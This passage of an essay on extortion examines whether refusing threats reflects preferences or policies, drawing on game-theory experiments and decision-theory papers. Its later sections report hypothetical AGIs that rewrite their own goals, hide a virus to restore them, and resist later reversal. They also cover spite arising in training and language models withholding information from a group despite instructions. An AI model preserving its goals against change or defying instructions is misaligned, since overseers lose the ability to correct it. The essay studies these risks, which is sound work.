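One explanation is that people who were going to punish anyway were more likely to threaten. The overall rate of punishment after Grab supports this, since it was about 30 per cent with or without messages. People who sent more threats also described themselves as more willing to punish unfairness. Another explanation is that threatening makes a person more likely to punish, as the anger model predicts. The overall rate could hide this effect, because second movers whose threats persuaded the first mover to share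 had no Grab to punish. Before they knew what the first mover would do, second movers in the deterrence games estimated their own chance of punishing a Grab at 45 per cent on average when they could send messages and 38 per cent when they could not.

Second movers were also more likely to punish if they had expected the first mover to share, even after controlling for whether they had made a threat. This is what we would expect if people punish out of disappointment, rather than from a constant level of spite or envy. But people may also dislike going back on their word, and those who expect their threats to work may be the ones who intend to carry them out. The experiment supports the anger model but doesn't rule out these explanations.

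The threats deterred first movers more than the actual rate of punishment justified. With the usual payoffs of 7 for sharing and 17 for an accepted Grab, grabbing earns more on average than sharing unless the chance of punishment exceeds 59 per cent. When messages were allowed, second movers punished only 31 per cent of Grabs in this version, so first movers who grabbed earned nearly 12 on average. Across all versions of the deterrence game, first movers who had received a message put the chance of punishment at 60 per cent on average. On the whole they seem to have overestimated the danger, though some may have shared because they had received an unusually convincing threat.

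### From unfair offers to extortion

Almost all of this evidence concerns people who turn down a gain. Few experiments have studied people who must hand over something they already have or suffer a greater loss. In the experiments on angry faces and messages, the threat comes from the person who might refuse a bad deal, so they show how refusers deter others, not how people respond to extortion.

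The closest case is the first movers who received threats. They could either give up a chance of getting $10 more or risk ending up with nothing, and about two thirds gave up the chance. This is some evidence against a widespread urge to defy threats, though not strong evidence, because the people making the threats were defending a division that many would think fairer than the alternative, and they weren't demanding money from the person they threatened.

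Refusing also costs more in the extortion game, relative to what the other party loses. A responder who turns down 20 per cent of the money gives up one unit for every four she takes from the proposer, while the target of extortion gives up two units for every three she takes from the threatener. In Dufwenberg and colleagues' experiment without messages, only 8 per cent of second movers punished when they had to give up one unit for every three. If people refuse only to hurt the other party, very few would refuse extortion, where doing so costs twice as much. If they refuse because they can't bear to comply, the rate could be much higher, but the impunity games don't measure how strong that feeling is when people are threatened.

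A direct test would give people their own money and compare their responses to the same losses from different causes. Some participants could choose between losing 10 by meeting another participant's demand and losing 20 when the other participant carries out a threat. Others could face the same choice after a computer simulates a flood. To exclude spite and envy, the experimenter could fix the other participant's payoff in advance, so that the threatened participant's choice would not affect it. If people chose the larger loss more often after a threat than after a flood, even when nobody could learn of their choice, that would be good evidence of submission aversion.

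## Whether resistance to threats can be separated from values

Someone who refuses a threat in private, at a loss to herself, may dislike submitting, or she may care only about her material payoff and be following a policy of refusing all threats, including private ones. Both explanations predict the same refusal. Decision theorists disagree about which fits people better, and it isn't obvious what evidence could settle the question.

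### The dispute over Parfitian filters

In 2010, SilasBarta's post *Morality as Parfitian-filtered Decision Theory?* started an argument about this on LessWrong, an online forum. The post begins with a version of Parfit's hitchhiker, a puzzle named after Derek Parfit. You are dying in a desert. Omega, a superbeing that can predict perfectly what you will do, rescues you only if it predicts that you will pay it one cent after you recover. The two of you never speak, so you make no promise. Once you are safe, paying gains you nothing, but only people who would pay survive to face the choice.

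SilasBarta calls this kind of situation a Parfitian filter. An agent gets through it only if it acts on benefits that its act can no longer cause. He thinks natural selection has filtered people in the same way, and that moral feelings are the result. He takes from Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real* the idea that a choice can be a means to an end without causing it. The feeling that you ought to pay Omega would then be a recognition that paying is a means of this kind.

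SilasBarta compares two explanations of why a survivor pays. One is that her utility function gives weight to Omega having the cent. The other is that she cares only about herself but chooses by a decision theory that gets people through the filter. He prefers the second, because the first also has to assume that she values Omega's gain for its own sake. He argues that the filter isn't an extra assumption, since both explanations have to include it. He explains prisoners who won't betray an accomplice in the same way, and even parents who look after their children, though he says he doesn't mean this cynically.

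A commenter called Perplexed disliked the whole approach, including the omniscient being, and preferred to assume that natural selection gave people an ordinary decision theory and then adjusted their utility functions. In this version, the hitchhiker promises to pay, and the driver is an ordinary person who judges from her body language that she probably isn't lying. She later pays because she would mind breaking her promise more than losing the money. "All of morality is there in the utility function", Perplexed wrote, so standard game theory can explain it. Guilt plays the same role in Frank's theory.

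For a target of extortion, SilasBarta's approach suggests a policy of refusal and Perplexed's suggests a dislike of submitting. Perplexed also argued against treating promises as constraints that people don't weigh against anything else, because almost anyone would break a promise if the stakes were high enough. This is a good argument against absolute rules, but a policy doesn't have to be absolute. For example, if one threatener in ten is unconditional and the others can predict the target, an agent with no dislike of submitting should refuse a demand for 10 only if the threatened harm is below 100.

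SilasBarta replied that people's choices don't reveal a unique utility function. He also thought that explaining choices by preferences becomes contrived, because someone who pays Omega without having promised anything would have to value keeping a promise that nobody received. Perplexed answered that we can measure how much a promise matters by comparing what people pay when they have made one with what they pay when they haven't. That comparison would work for ordinary drivers, but Perplexed refused to consider the version with Omega, saying that natural selection never tested anyone in it.

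SilasBarta's appeal to simplicity is weaker than it looks, because it needs the extra assumption that the survivors have an unusual decision theory. A filter selects agents by what they do, so a person who likes paying her rescuers gets through as easily as a person with that decision theory. His example of parents also counts against him. A mother who learns that her child is infertile doesn't stop caring about the child, although her care can no longer help pass on her genes. A strategy for getting through the filter would make an exception for this case. Perplexed's explanation, that parents include their children's welfare in their own utility functions, fits much better.

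### Preference or strategy

The AI researcher Richard Ngo has considered the same choice for moral principles such as honesty and fairness, which a rational agent might follow even if it were selfish. One reason to count them as values is that people care about honesty for its own sake, probably because this was the most robust way for cooperation to evolve. Another is that such concerns outlast their usefulness. Love may have evolved because it strengthened relationships, but most people would still want it in the world if it stopped being useful.

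On the other side, Ngo worries about double counting, which happens if a target adds a dislike of submitting on top of losses it has already included. He also finds it hard to express principles like honesty as part of a utility function over outcomes, because nobody seems to want to maximize honesty in the universe. As a compromise, he values people's welfare and their ability to pursue their goals, and treats honesty and fairness as strategies, though he follows them strictly.

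The difficulty about quantities also arises for threats, and it affects how we should represent the preference. Suppose we represented resistance as a bonus of 25 for refusing instead of a penalty for complying. A target of extortion would then value refusal at 5, which is more than the 0 it gets when nobody threatens it, so it would seek out extortionists. Few people who hate giving in to threats want to receive more of them. A penalty for complying avoids this problem, because an agent that never complies never incurs it.

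The penalty also has to apply only to the target's own submissions. If a target minded anyone's submission equally, it would give in to one threat to stop two strangers from giving in to others. Even a target that minded only its own submissions would submit today if this were the only way to avoid submitting twice next week. A target that would refuse even then isn't trying to minimize how often it submits. It may be following a rule, or it may have a preference that concerns only what it is doing now.

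### Yudkowsky's reading of human refusals

Economists often describe a person who turns down money in an ultimatum game as irrational, though perhaps usefully so. Yudkowsky thinks people's refusals look more like the choices of rational agents who understand one another's reasoning. He cites the acceptance rates below for a division of $10. The last two columns are for people who scored well on the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have tempting wrong answers.

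| Offer | Accepted, average subject | Proposer's expected gain | Accepted, high scorers | Proposer's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 96% | $4.80 | 99% | $4.95 |
| $4 | 79% | $4.74 | 92% | $5.52 |
| $3 | 45% | $3.15 | 51% | $3.57 |
| $2 | 27% | $2.16 | 33% | $2.64 |
| $1 | 20% | $1.80 | 26% | $2.34 |

With average subjects, a proposer does worse the less he offers. Yudkowsky suggests that responders may be following a rule of giving the proposer, on average, about as much as he tried to give them. This is much harsher than Yudkowsky's own acceptance rule, which makes a low offer only slightly worse for the proposer than a fair one. But he thinks the harshness could make sense in a population that includes some "doves", who accept almost anything. If ordinary responders accepted $3 70 per cent of the time and doves accepted it 90 per cent of the time, a proposer would gain by offering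 $3 to everyone if more than one responder in fourteen was a dove.

Yudkowsky also argues that useful irrationality doesn't explain why people want about half. Someone throwing a tantrum to get a better deal might as easily demand $9 as $5. As further evidence, he cites people's willingness to accept a low offer when the proposer could not make a better one. He acknowledges that people can't read each other's minds as the agents in his theory can. But he suggests that they may have a good sense of whom they are likely to meet, or that evolution may have given them instincts that fit an equilibrium among such agents.

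The acceptance rates are weak evidence for this interpretation, because a mixture of people with fixed tastes would produce them too. Suppose each person has a minimum offer and accepts anything at or above it. Then 20 per cent of average subjects would accept $1, 7 per cent would want at least $2, 18 per cent at least $3, 34 per cent at least $4 and 17 per cent at least $5, while 4 per cent would refuse even an equal split. None of these people would be randomizing or thinking about the proposer's incentives. To distinguish the two explanations, an experimenter would have to make the same person the same offer many times.

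Envy also explains why demands stop at about half, since an envious person has no reason to refuse an equal split. The high scorers give proposers a reason to be unfair, because offering $4 earns the proposer $5.52 on average and offering $5 earns only $4.95. A policy for deterring unfair offers should remove that incentive. Yudkowsky shows that a responder can turn down money without being irrational, but his evidence doesn't show whether real responders refuse because of a policy or because of what they want.

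### How a utility function can imitate any policy

More observations of the same kind would not solve this problem. A history is a record of everything that happens, including what the agent does. For any policy, a utility function can assign 1 to every history in which the agent always follows that policy and 0 to every other history. An agent with this utility function maximizes its utility by following the policy, whatever other agents do.

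In the extortion game, the utility function for the policy of refusing assigns 1 if no threat arrives, 1 if a threat arrives and the target refuses, and 0 if the target complies. For the policy of complying, the values are 1, 0 and 1. This also works for a random policy. If a target uses a randomizing device to refuse seven times in ten, the history includes the device's result, so the utility function can reward the target for following it.

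An agent with these utilities doesn't care whether it loses its shop. A more plausible version keeps the material payoff and subtracts a penalty whenever the agent departs from its policy. If the policy is to refuse, and the target can depart from it only by complying with a threat, this penalty is submission aversion. The target of extortion refuses if the penalty is more than 10. So for a given game, we can always redescribe an agent that refuses by policy as one that dislikes giving in, which is another form of the emptiness objection.

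### Replacing commitment with unusual payoffs

Economists who study reputation have examined how far such redescriptions can go. Their models often include commitment types, players who can only follow one fixed plan. In 1982, David Kreps and colleagues modeled two players who repeat a Prisoner's Dilemma a known number of times. In each round, both get 5 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, he gets 6 and the other gets 0. Two players known to be selfish will defect in every round. But suppose there is a small chance that one of them can only play tit-for-tat, which means cooperating at first and then copying the other's last move. If the game is long enough, selfish players will cooperate in all but a few rounds, because each of them benefits from the possibility of a committed player.

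Weinstein and Yildiz (2016), in *Reputation without commitment in finitely repeated games*, note that a player who gets a payoff of 1 for following tit-for-tat and 0 for anything else will behave like a player committed to tit-for-tat. This is the same device as a utility function over histories. But they point out that such a payoff breaks the usual rules of a repeated game, in which a player's total payoff is the sum of his payoffs from each round, and each round's payoff depends only on what the players did in that round. Under those rules, the most direct way of changing the payoffs produces only players who always cooperate or always defect, and neither kind makes selfish players cooperate.

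A fixed penalty for each submission is enough to explain why a shopkeeper refuses every extortionist. If he refuses only people who have threatened him before, his plan depends on the past, and a fixed penalty can't explain it unless he also thinks that his circumstances have changed.

Weinstein and Yildiz's main result is that unusual beliefs can produce behavior that unusual payoffs can't. For any plan, they construct a player whose total payoff is the ordinary sum of his payoffs in each round, and for whom that plan is the only reasonable one. This player doesn't know his own payoffs. He expects to learn about them from the other player's moves, and expects the other player to reward some of his own. With the right beliefs, he follows tit-for-tat, or any other plan, because he thinks it is best for him. Selfish opponents can't tell him apart from a committed player and have no reason to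 treat him differently.

Weinstein and Yildiz (2016), in *Supplement to “Reputation without commitment in finitely repeated games”*, consider a researcher who sees the outcomes of many such games but doesn't know what the players believe. If there is a 5 per cent chance of a committed player in one model and a 6 per cent chance of an unusual player in the other, the possible patterns of outcomes differ by only about 1 per cent. This gap can be made as small as one likes, so random variation in the data would prevent the researcher from ruling out either model.

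The theorem concerns repeated games in which both players move at once, so it doesn't apply directly to a single act of extortion. But it suggests another explanation of refusal. A shopkeeper may refuse because he thinks, for reasons nobody else knows, that his neighbours will reward him for holding out, even if he doesn't dislike submitting and has no policy of refusing.

Weinstein and Yildiz also prove that the redescription fails if we restrict the payoffs enough. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, defecting is always better by 1. If everyone knows that each payoff is less than 0.5 away from the figure above, defecting must still be better, and the players defect in every round however long the game is. We can restrict the extortion game in the same way. If the target's utilities are less than 5 away from its material payoffs, complying is worth more than −15 and refusing is worth less than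 −15. A target that chooses the best available act will then comply, so something other than its preferences must explain a refusal.

Weinstein and Yildiz's construction depends on players not knowing their own payoffs. They say it is an open question how much of the result would remain if everyone knew their own payoffs. This limit matters here because people who receive threats often know quite well what they stand to lose.

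### Inferring preferences without assuming rationality

So far the only question has been which utility function to give an agent that maximizes it. People make mistakes, so anyone inferring their preferences has to decide which of their choices were mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) study this problem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* because some researchers hope that AI systems will learn what people want by watching what they do.

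They describe an agent as a pair of a reward function and a planner. The reward function specifies how good each act is in each situation. The planner turns a reward function into a policy, and it contains all the agent's rationality, biases and limitations. A pair fits the agent if its planner turns its reward function into the policy the agent follows.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that every reward function fits every policy if we choose a suitable planner, because for any policy there is a planner that produces it whatever the reward function is. An agent with that planner could want anything. This is true even if the observer knows exactly what the agent would do in every situation, so more data about its behavior wouldn't help.

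For a target that refuses extortion, at least four descriptions fit:

- It dislikes submitting and chooses the best act each time.
- It cares only about its material payoff and chooses the best policy.
- It cares only about its material payoff and panics when somebody threatens it.
- It loves paying extortionists, but always does what it likes least.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that we can't reject the last description, absurd as it sounds, on the grounds that simpler ones are available. They measure the simplicity of a planner and reward function together by the length of the shortest computer program that generates both. If we reverse the sign of the reward function and make the planner pursue the opposite of whatever it receives, the policy stays the same and the program is hardly any longer. So a description in which the agent hates what it seems to love is about as simple as the ordinary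 one.

The simplest descriptions of an agent as a reward and a planner are also uninformative. Two such pairs fit any policy. One gives a reward of 1 for following the policy and 0 for anything else, with a planner that picks the act with the highest immediate reward. The other gives no reward for anything, with a planner that always produces the policy. Any pair that fits contains enough information to work out the policy, and a short program can then generate these trivial pairs from it, so they are about as simple as any description can be.

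Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but don't prove, that a description we would accept is longer because it has to include how strong each of the agent's biases is and when it operates. Their overall argument also depends on the programming language, since someone could design a language in which the right description is the shortest.

This is a problem for SilasBarta's argument that paying Omega out of self-interest is the simpler explanation. Simplicity can favour one of two explanations over the other, but if it were our only guide, we would have to reject both in favour of the explanation that the survivor just does what she does.

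Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as reasonable behaviour, and that no amount of observation can supply them. People evidently share some of these assumptions, because they often agree about when someone is being irrational. But one person may see a refuser as proud while another sees the same refuser as foolish, even if they agree about everything the refuser would do.

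### Cases that tell the two apart

We can distinguish a policy from a dislike if we assume that only a few utility functions are possible. Suppose an agent is one of two types. The policy agent's utility is its material payoff, and it follows the policy with the best average result under its initial probabilities. The averse agent subtracts 15 from its material payoff if it complies with a threat, and it chooses the best act each time. One threatener in ten is unconditional, and the rest are strategic and can predict what a target will do.

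In the ordinary extortion game, both agents refuse. The policy agent loses 2 on average by refusing and 10 by complying. For the averse agent, refusing is worth −20 and complying is worth −25.

Suppose the target can recognize an unconditional threatener. The policy agent gives in and loses 10 instead of 20, because a policy can treat recognizable people differently and refusing this person prevents nothing. The averse agent still refuses, because giving in would be worth −25 to it.

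This prediction assumes that giving in doesn't create more unconditional threateners. Suppose a fraction m of strategic threateners could bind themselves to threaten unconditionally, and would do so if they benefited. A policy of giving in to unconditional threateners then loses 10 × (0.1 + 0.9m) on average, whereas refusing everyone still loses 2. Giving in is better only if m is less than 1/9. If m is greater, the policy agent also refuses, and the case doesn't distinguish the two agents.

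Raising the threatened harm from 20 to 30 reverses the difference. Complying is still worth −25 to the averse agent, but refusing is now worth −30, so it complies. The policy agent loses 3 on average by refusing and 10 by complying, so it refuses. A strategic threatener who knew a target's penalty was 15 could therefore extort money from it by threatening more than 25 units of harm, but this would not work on the policy agent.

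This difference depends on the penalty staying at 15 when the threat becomes more serious. Someone who found it more humiliating to give in to a worse threat might still refuse. The difference also depends on how common unconditional threateners are. If four in ten were unconditional, the policy agent would lose 10 by complying, and by refusing would lose an average of 8 when the harm was 20 and 12 when it was 30. Both agents would then switch from refusing to complying at the higher harm.

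If a flood, not a person, threatens a loss of 20, both agents spend 10 on pumps. The averse agent isn't complying with anyone, and the policy agent knows that its policy doesn't affect floods. This case doesn't distinguish the two agents from each other, but it does distinguish them from other kinds of refuser. Someone who can't bear being forced into anything, even by the weather, might refuse to buy the pumps, and so might someone who follows a crude rule of never accepting a loss under pressure.

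Finally, suppose somebody offers to remove the agent's disposition, so that it will comply with any threat. The offer is secret, so threateners still believe that the agent will refuse. Strategic threateners therefore don't threaten it either way, and the change matters only when the agent meets an unconditional threatener. The policy agent accepts, because its average loss falls from 2 to 1. The averse agent declines, because it judges its future submissions by its present preferences, and its average utility would therefore fall from −2 to −2.5.

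The secrecy has to be complete, because if strategic threateners could predict that the policy agent would accept such an offer, they would all threaten it. It would then lose 10 on average, so it would decline as well. The averse agent has reason to keep the disposition if it objects to the act of submitting, but if it objects only to how submitting feels, it has reason to accept, because it would no longer have the feeling.

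| Case | Policy agent | Averse agent (penalty of 15) | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary extortion | Refuses | Refuses | Strategic threateners can predict the target |
| Recognizable unconditional threatener | Complies | Refuses | Giving in creates few new unconditional threateners |
| Harm of 30 | Refuses | Complies | The penalty doesn't grow with the harm |
| Flood | Pays | Pays | Only threats trigger the penalty |
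| Secret removal of the disposition | Accepts | Declines | Nobody can predict or discover the change, and the agent dislikes the fact of submitting |

The averse agent is more stubborn than the other agent towards the unconditional threatener but less stubborn when the harm is greater, so the two can't differ only in how stubborn they are. If an agent is one of these two, an observer who saw it in both cases could tell which.

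One could still describe the policy agent as averse to submitting to threats. The penalty for submitting would have to grow with the threatened harm and vanish whenever the agent recognized an unconditional threatener or no one could predict or find out what the agent did. But this penalty would apply only where a policy of refusal prevents losses, and one would have to work out the best policy before calculating it, so the utility function would add nothing to the explanation.

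Unusual beliefs can also make the difference hard to detect, as Weinstein and Yildiz's theorem suggests. A policy agent might refuse a man who seemed to threaten unconditionally because it suspected him of pretending. So we can use the cases to tell the difference only if we know roughly what the agent believes.

### Reasons, new information and welfare

If we put no restrictions on the utility function, we therefore can't separate an agent's resistance from its values by its behaviour alone. But a policy agent and an averse agent that always acted alike would still refuse for different reasons, would have to respond differently to some possible discoveries, and would be harmed by different things.

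The policy agent refuses because being a refuser spares it other threats, while the averse agent refuses because it dislikes submitting. Asking people for their reasons helps somewhat, but they may not know them. SilasBarta mentions interviews that the philosopher and psychologist Joshua Greene discussed in his dissertation. People defended a moral judgement by pointing to bad consequences that the interviewers had designed the cases to rule out. They still kept to the judgement and said they just knew that the act was wrong.

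Greene took this as a sign that people rely too much on poor intuitions. SilasBarta thinks we should expect this if selection gave people good policies long before they could explain them. The interviews fit a third explanation equally well, that people object to the act for its own sake and mention consequences because they think they should. A stated reason is therefore better evidence of a person's motive if she would change her mind when the reason stopped being true.

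Suppose both agents learn that threateners can't tell refusers from compliers and will threaten everyone. Refusing no longer prevents threats, so the policy agent starts giving in. The averse agent continues to refuse because it still dislikes submitting. People seem to be somewhere in between. About a third of the students in Hefei turned down an unfair offer even when nobody could find out. This is hard to explain as a policy that they adjust to circumstances, though some may have been following a habit that serves them well elsewhere.

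Deterrence probably explains why many people dislike giving in to threats, but it probably isn't their reason for refusing. SilasBarta and Perplexed could both be right if one was explaining the origin of the dislike and the other people's reason for refusing. But SilasBarta goes further and suggests that the people themselves may care only about their own benefit.

The difference matters most to anyone who wants to help these agents. Suppose the policy agent and the averse agent each give in once, in a moment of weakness, and lose 10. If an agent's welfare depends on getting what it prefers, 10 units would fully compensate the policy agent, but the averse agent would need 25. If both had instead refused and lost 20, each would need 20.

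The trivial utility function over histories gives yet another answer. A shopkeeper who refuses a threat and loses his shop has followed his policy perfectly, so his utility is 1, the same as if nobody had threatened him. By this measure he has lost nothing and nobody owes him anything. The function predicts everything he does, but it is plainly wrong about how well his life is going.

Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to give a general reason to take such errors seriously. If a helper can't rule out any reward function, then whatever it does, there is some reward function by which its mistake is at least half as bad as the worst mistake possible. To do better, the helper has to assume something about the shopkeeper that his behaviour can't prove, such as that he would rather have kept his shop.

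## Changing one's own utility function to deter threats

So far we have treated the shopkeeper's preferences as fixed, even if they are hard to discover. An agent that could choose its preferences might deliberately give itself a dislike of submitting to threats. People can change their preferences only slowly and imperfectly, but a computer program might be able to edit the part of itself that sets its goals, so much of the writing on this question is about artificial agents.

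### A power only to lower one's utility

In *Blackmail, promises and self-punishment*, Pruss (2015) imagines that John blackmails Patrick, who can be sure that paying once will end the matter. Patrick follows causal decision theory, so he pays. John is good at predicting Patrick and would not have risked blackmailing him if he had expected a refusal. Patrick could adopt a policy of refusing, but once blackmailed he would do better to pay.

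Pruss therefore considers an agent that can lower the utility of any outcome but can never raise it. He treats this as a model of commitment, in which a promise lowers the utility of breaking it without raising the utility of keeping it. If keeping a promise raised utility, people would have a reason to promise to do things they were going to do anyway, like eating breakfast. The agent could also lower the utility of giving in by building a robot that shocks it whenever it does.

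Suppose the target in the extortion game lowers its utility of complying by 12, from −10 to −22. It will then refuse, since refusing gives it −20, and this deters strategic threateners who can see the change. If a threat arrives anyway, the target could make itself comply by lowering its utility of refusing to −23, but it would then get −22 instead of −20. It would gain only by raising its utility of complying again, which it can't do.

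Whether the target needs this restriction depends on what utility measures. Pruss told a commenter that failing to keep a commitment is itself a loss of wellbeing, even if the person feels no guilt. On this view, a target that could restore the utility of complying to −10 would be better off doing so. But if utility only represents what the target wants, the restriction is unnecessary. The target has no reason to remove the penalty because it judges future submissions by its present preferences, like the averse agent that declines to have its disposition removed.

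The robot leaves the agent's preferences unchanged. It adds pain, which the agent already disliked, to one of the outcomes, much as the bet made by Schelling's house buyer adds a penalty to any price above $16,000.

### An artificial agent that hates giving in

*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes a hypothetical artificial general intelligence (AGI), a program with abilities as broad as a person's, that at first wants only to maximize the number of paperclips. As it learns more, it realizes that someone could force concessions from it by threatening to destroy paperclips. It therefore gives itself "enormous disutility from ever giving in to blackmail", in a way that convinces potential blackmailers that the change is real.

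Miller and colleagues think an AGI would usually make such a change only if it expects to do better by its old utility function, cares how other agents treat it, and has a utility function that they can at least partly observe. The emotions Frank describes must also meet the last condition. An AGI that quickly became more powerful than everyone else would not meet the second condition and would keep its original goals.

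Miller and colleagues present this as a challenge to the orthogonality thesis, Nick Bostrom's claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. If only a fairly intelligent agent would work out that it should hate giving in to threats, its goals depend partly on its intelligence. They distinguish a strong version of the thesis, that nearly every pair of goal and intelligence is possible in any environment, from a weak version, that each pair is possible in some environment. They claim to have counterexamples only to the strong version, since an agent with no rivals has no reason to change its goals.

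In their most extreme case, many AGIs with the same technology compete for the resources they need to survive, and falling slightly behind is fatal. An AGI that devotes more of its utility function to influencing the others gets more resources. Unless the AGIs agree on a limit, the survivors give up nearly all their original goals and may end up with almost the same utility function.

A dislike of submitting weakens the thesis much less on its own. It is compatible with nearly any other goal, so an AGI that refuses blackmail can still aim to make paperclips. An updateless AGI could also refuse blackmail without changing its goals. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of decision theory probably matters for blackmail, but they leave it aside.

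### Judging the change by the old preferences and the new

The agent has to decide whether to change its utility function while it still has its original preferences, which in the extortion game are its material payoffs. The table shows the value of each outcome under the original and new utility functions, where the new one subtracts 12 for complying.

| Situation | Result | Original utility | New utility |
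|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | Threat, target complies | −10 | −22 |
| After the change, strategic threatener | No threat | 0 | 0 |
| After the change, unconditional threatener | Threat, target refuses | −20 | −20 |

If one threatener in ten is unconditional and the others can see the change, the target's average loss falls from 10 to 2 by the original measure, as it does for any visible refuser. By the new measure, the loss falls from 22 to 2. Both measures therefore favour the change, and by the original measure the target should be willing to give up as much as 8 units per encounter to make it.

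When an unconditional threatener appears, refusing is 10 worse than complying under the target's original utility function, so the target would do better by that function to change back. But refusing is 2 better than complying under its new function. The target acts on its new preferences, so it refuses and doesn't want to change back.

The original agent could foresee this loss and still choose the change, but it would prefer to deter threats without risking any loss. Miller and colleagues suggest that it might hide a virus near its own code to restore its old utility function later. Like secretly removing a disposition, this would halve the target's average loss if nobody suspected it. But strategic threateners who thought the chance of a reversal was above one third would threaten the target anyway. The changed agent would also want to prevent the reversal, and Miller and colleagues expect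 it to spend resources on doing so.

A series of changes to an agent's utility function can produce a result that the original agent would hate, even if each change looks good when the agent makes it. Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip maximizer and a thumbtack maximizer that form an alliance by agreeing to value both objects equally. The two maximizers then meet a powerful AGI that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips, and threatens war unless they adopt its goals. They agree, because peace will allow so many extra thumbtacks that it is better even by their new utility functions. The former paperclip maximizer now wants to rid the universe of paperclips. It could have prevented this by also giving itself a strong dislike of any later change that would be worse by its original goals.

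### How much to dislike submitting

By the original utility function, an "enormous" penalty is a mistake if some threateners are unconditional and the harm can be very large. For a demand of 10 and one unconditional threatener in ten, refusing stops being worthwhile at the harm of 100 calculated earlier, so the best penalty is 90. In general, for a demand of d and a fraction ε of unconditional threateners, the best penalty is

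s = d × (1 − ε) / ε

With an ε of 0.1, this is nine times the demand. The formula assumes that threateners can't choose how much harm to threaten. If they can, strategic ones will threaten just enough to make the target pay, and a larger penalty may be worth its risks.

An agent also has to decide what counts as giving in. Miller and colleagues ask how it would distinguish blackmail from a demand for $80 out of $100, a reasonable request for $50, or a barista's refusal to sell a latte for less than $3.95. It might also want to be able to bribe some of its enemies into an alliance. In the example above, changing its utility function saves the target 8 units per encounter with a threatener. But if it mistakes ordinary bargains for threats and turns down four worth 10 units each for every five threateners it meets, it loses the whole saving.

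### How training could make an agent spiteful

An artificial agent might also acquire hostile preferences without anyone choosing them. In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) call an agent spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it wants to frustrate others' preferences for its own satisfaction. This definition is broader than a constant negative weight on another's payoff. It includes vengefulness and hostility towards a particular group, but not punishing someone only to deter others.

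They describe four ways in which training could produce spite:

- It might make other agents in training concede more, because they believe that the spiteful agent will accept large losses in a conflict.
- It might directly raise an agent's score. If training keeps only the best of several competing agents, hurting a rival helps even if the rival never changes its behaviour.
- An agent that learns from human examples might copy people who retaliate when it doesn't benefit them.
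- Training might produce a useful habit of punishing that the agent then applies too widely or too harshly.

One of their examples of the last problem involves a punishment so severe that no agent in training ever provokes it. Since nobody carries it out, training never corrects its severity. The same could happen with submission aversion. If every threatener in training is strategic, demands 10 and threatens a harm of 20, a visible penalty of 12 for submitting prevents all threats, and so does one of 12,000. Agents with these penalties would behave differently only if an unconditional threatener later threatened a harm of 1,000, because the agent with the smaller penalty would give in and the other would refuse.

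Macé and colleagues suggest selecting agents by their own results instead of their rank, removing vengeful examples from the training data, and replacing zero-sum games. They are not confident that these measures would work on an AI system whose goals its developers had otherwise failed to control, but they see reason to try because agents tend to preserve their preferences, so an early influence might last.

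### Why spite makes conflict feel cheaper

A spiteful agent loses less utility in a conflict because it values the other side's losses, and it gains more from winning because the other side ends up with less. In the extortion game, a target with σ = 1 values refusal at −15, even though it loses 20 units.

Spite is worse in threateners. A spiteful threatener gets −5 + 20σ from carrying out the harm, which is positive if σ exceeds 1/4. It would then rather harm the target than walk away, so it doesn't need to commit in advance and would do the harm even without making a demand.

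Macé and colleagues add that spite doesn't by definition raise the expected losses from conflict. The extortion game shows how it could lower them. Suppose a target refuses a third of all threats, which is too few to deter anyone. Threateners then carry out the harm in a third of encounters and destroy an average of 8.3 units. If the target becomes spiteful enough to refuse every time, and threateners can see this, only the tenth who threaten unconditionally will still threaten it, and the average destruction falls to 2.5 units. But if the target had previously always complied, the average would rise from 0 to 2.5.

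Submission aversion carries part of the same danger. It can lead an agent to refuse a demand it would otherwise have paid, with destructive results, and two agents that both refuse to back down may ruin each other. Miller and colleagues give the example of two agents dividing $100 who both get nothing because each would suffer enormous disutility from getting less than $80. Submission-averse agents would risk a similar result if each saw the other's demands as threats.

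But submission aversion lowers the value an agent places on settling without raising the value it places on conflict. The target still values refusal at −20, and a submission-averse threatener still loses 5 by carrying out the harm, however large its s. Macé and colleagues list excessive concern for honour or status separately from spite as a motive that might make conflict more likely, and submission aversion seems closer to that concern than to spite.

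They also consider whether making an AI system less spiteful would lead others to offer it worse deals. They expect this effect to be small, because others may know little about its preferences or may have already committed. For the same reasons, giving an AI system a dislike of submitting to threats might deter few of them.

### Signs of spite in language models

Researchers have begun to look for this behaviour in language models. According to *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026), several studies have found that these models, like people, reject low offers in the ultimatum game unless instructed to act as purely rational maximizers. We would expect this if the models imitate people. But the behaviour depends so much on instructions that it doesn't look like a preference the models would protect.

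*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports on a game in which players contribute to a common fund and can then pay to punish each other. The models punished high contributors more than low ones. People sometimes do this in retaliation for being punished, but the models showed almost no such tendency. The correlation between the punishment a model received in one round and the punishment it gave in the next was between −0.13 and 0.12. Where the bias against high contributors was strongest, it appeared in the first round, before any model had been punished. This is evidence against vengefulness, though the models may have been spiteful more generally or may have misunderstood the purpose of punishment.

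In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), eight language models worked on tasks that required information from one another. They lost nothing by sharing it, and their instructions were to make the group succeed. Some models withheld useful information anyway, with no benefit to themselves, and more capable models were not reliably more cooperative. Because sharing required no sacrifice, even a tiny σ could explain the withholding, so it doesn't show that the models would give anything up to hurt one another.

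None of these experiments involves extortion. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues did test threats. They noticed in preliminary trials that some models seemed inclined never to give in, and found that even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to harmful ones. Neither result fits submission aversion well, because a model that gives in to pointless threats apparently lacks that aversion, and a model that always refuses may only be following a rule.

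### Surrogate goals

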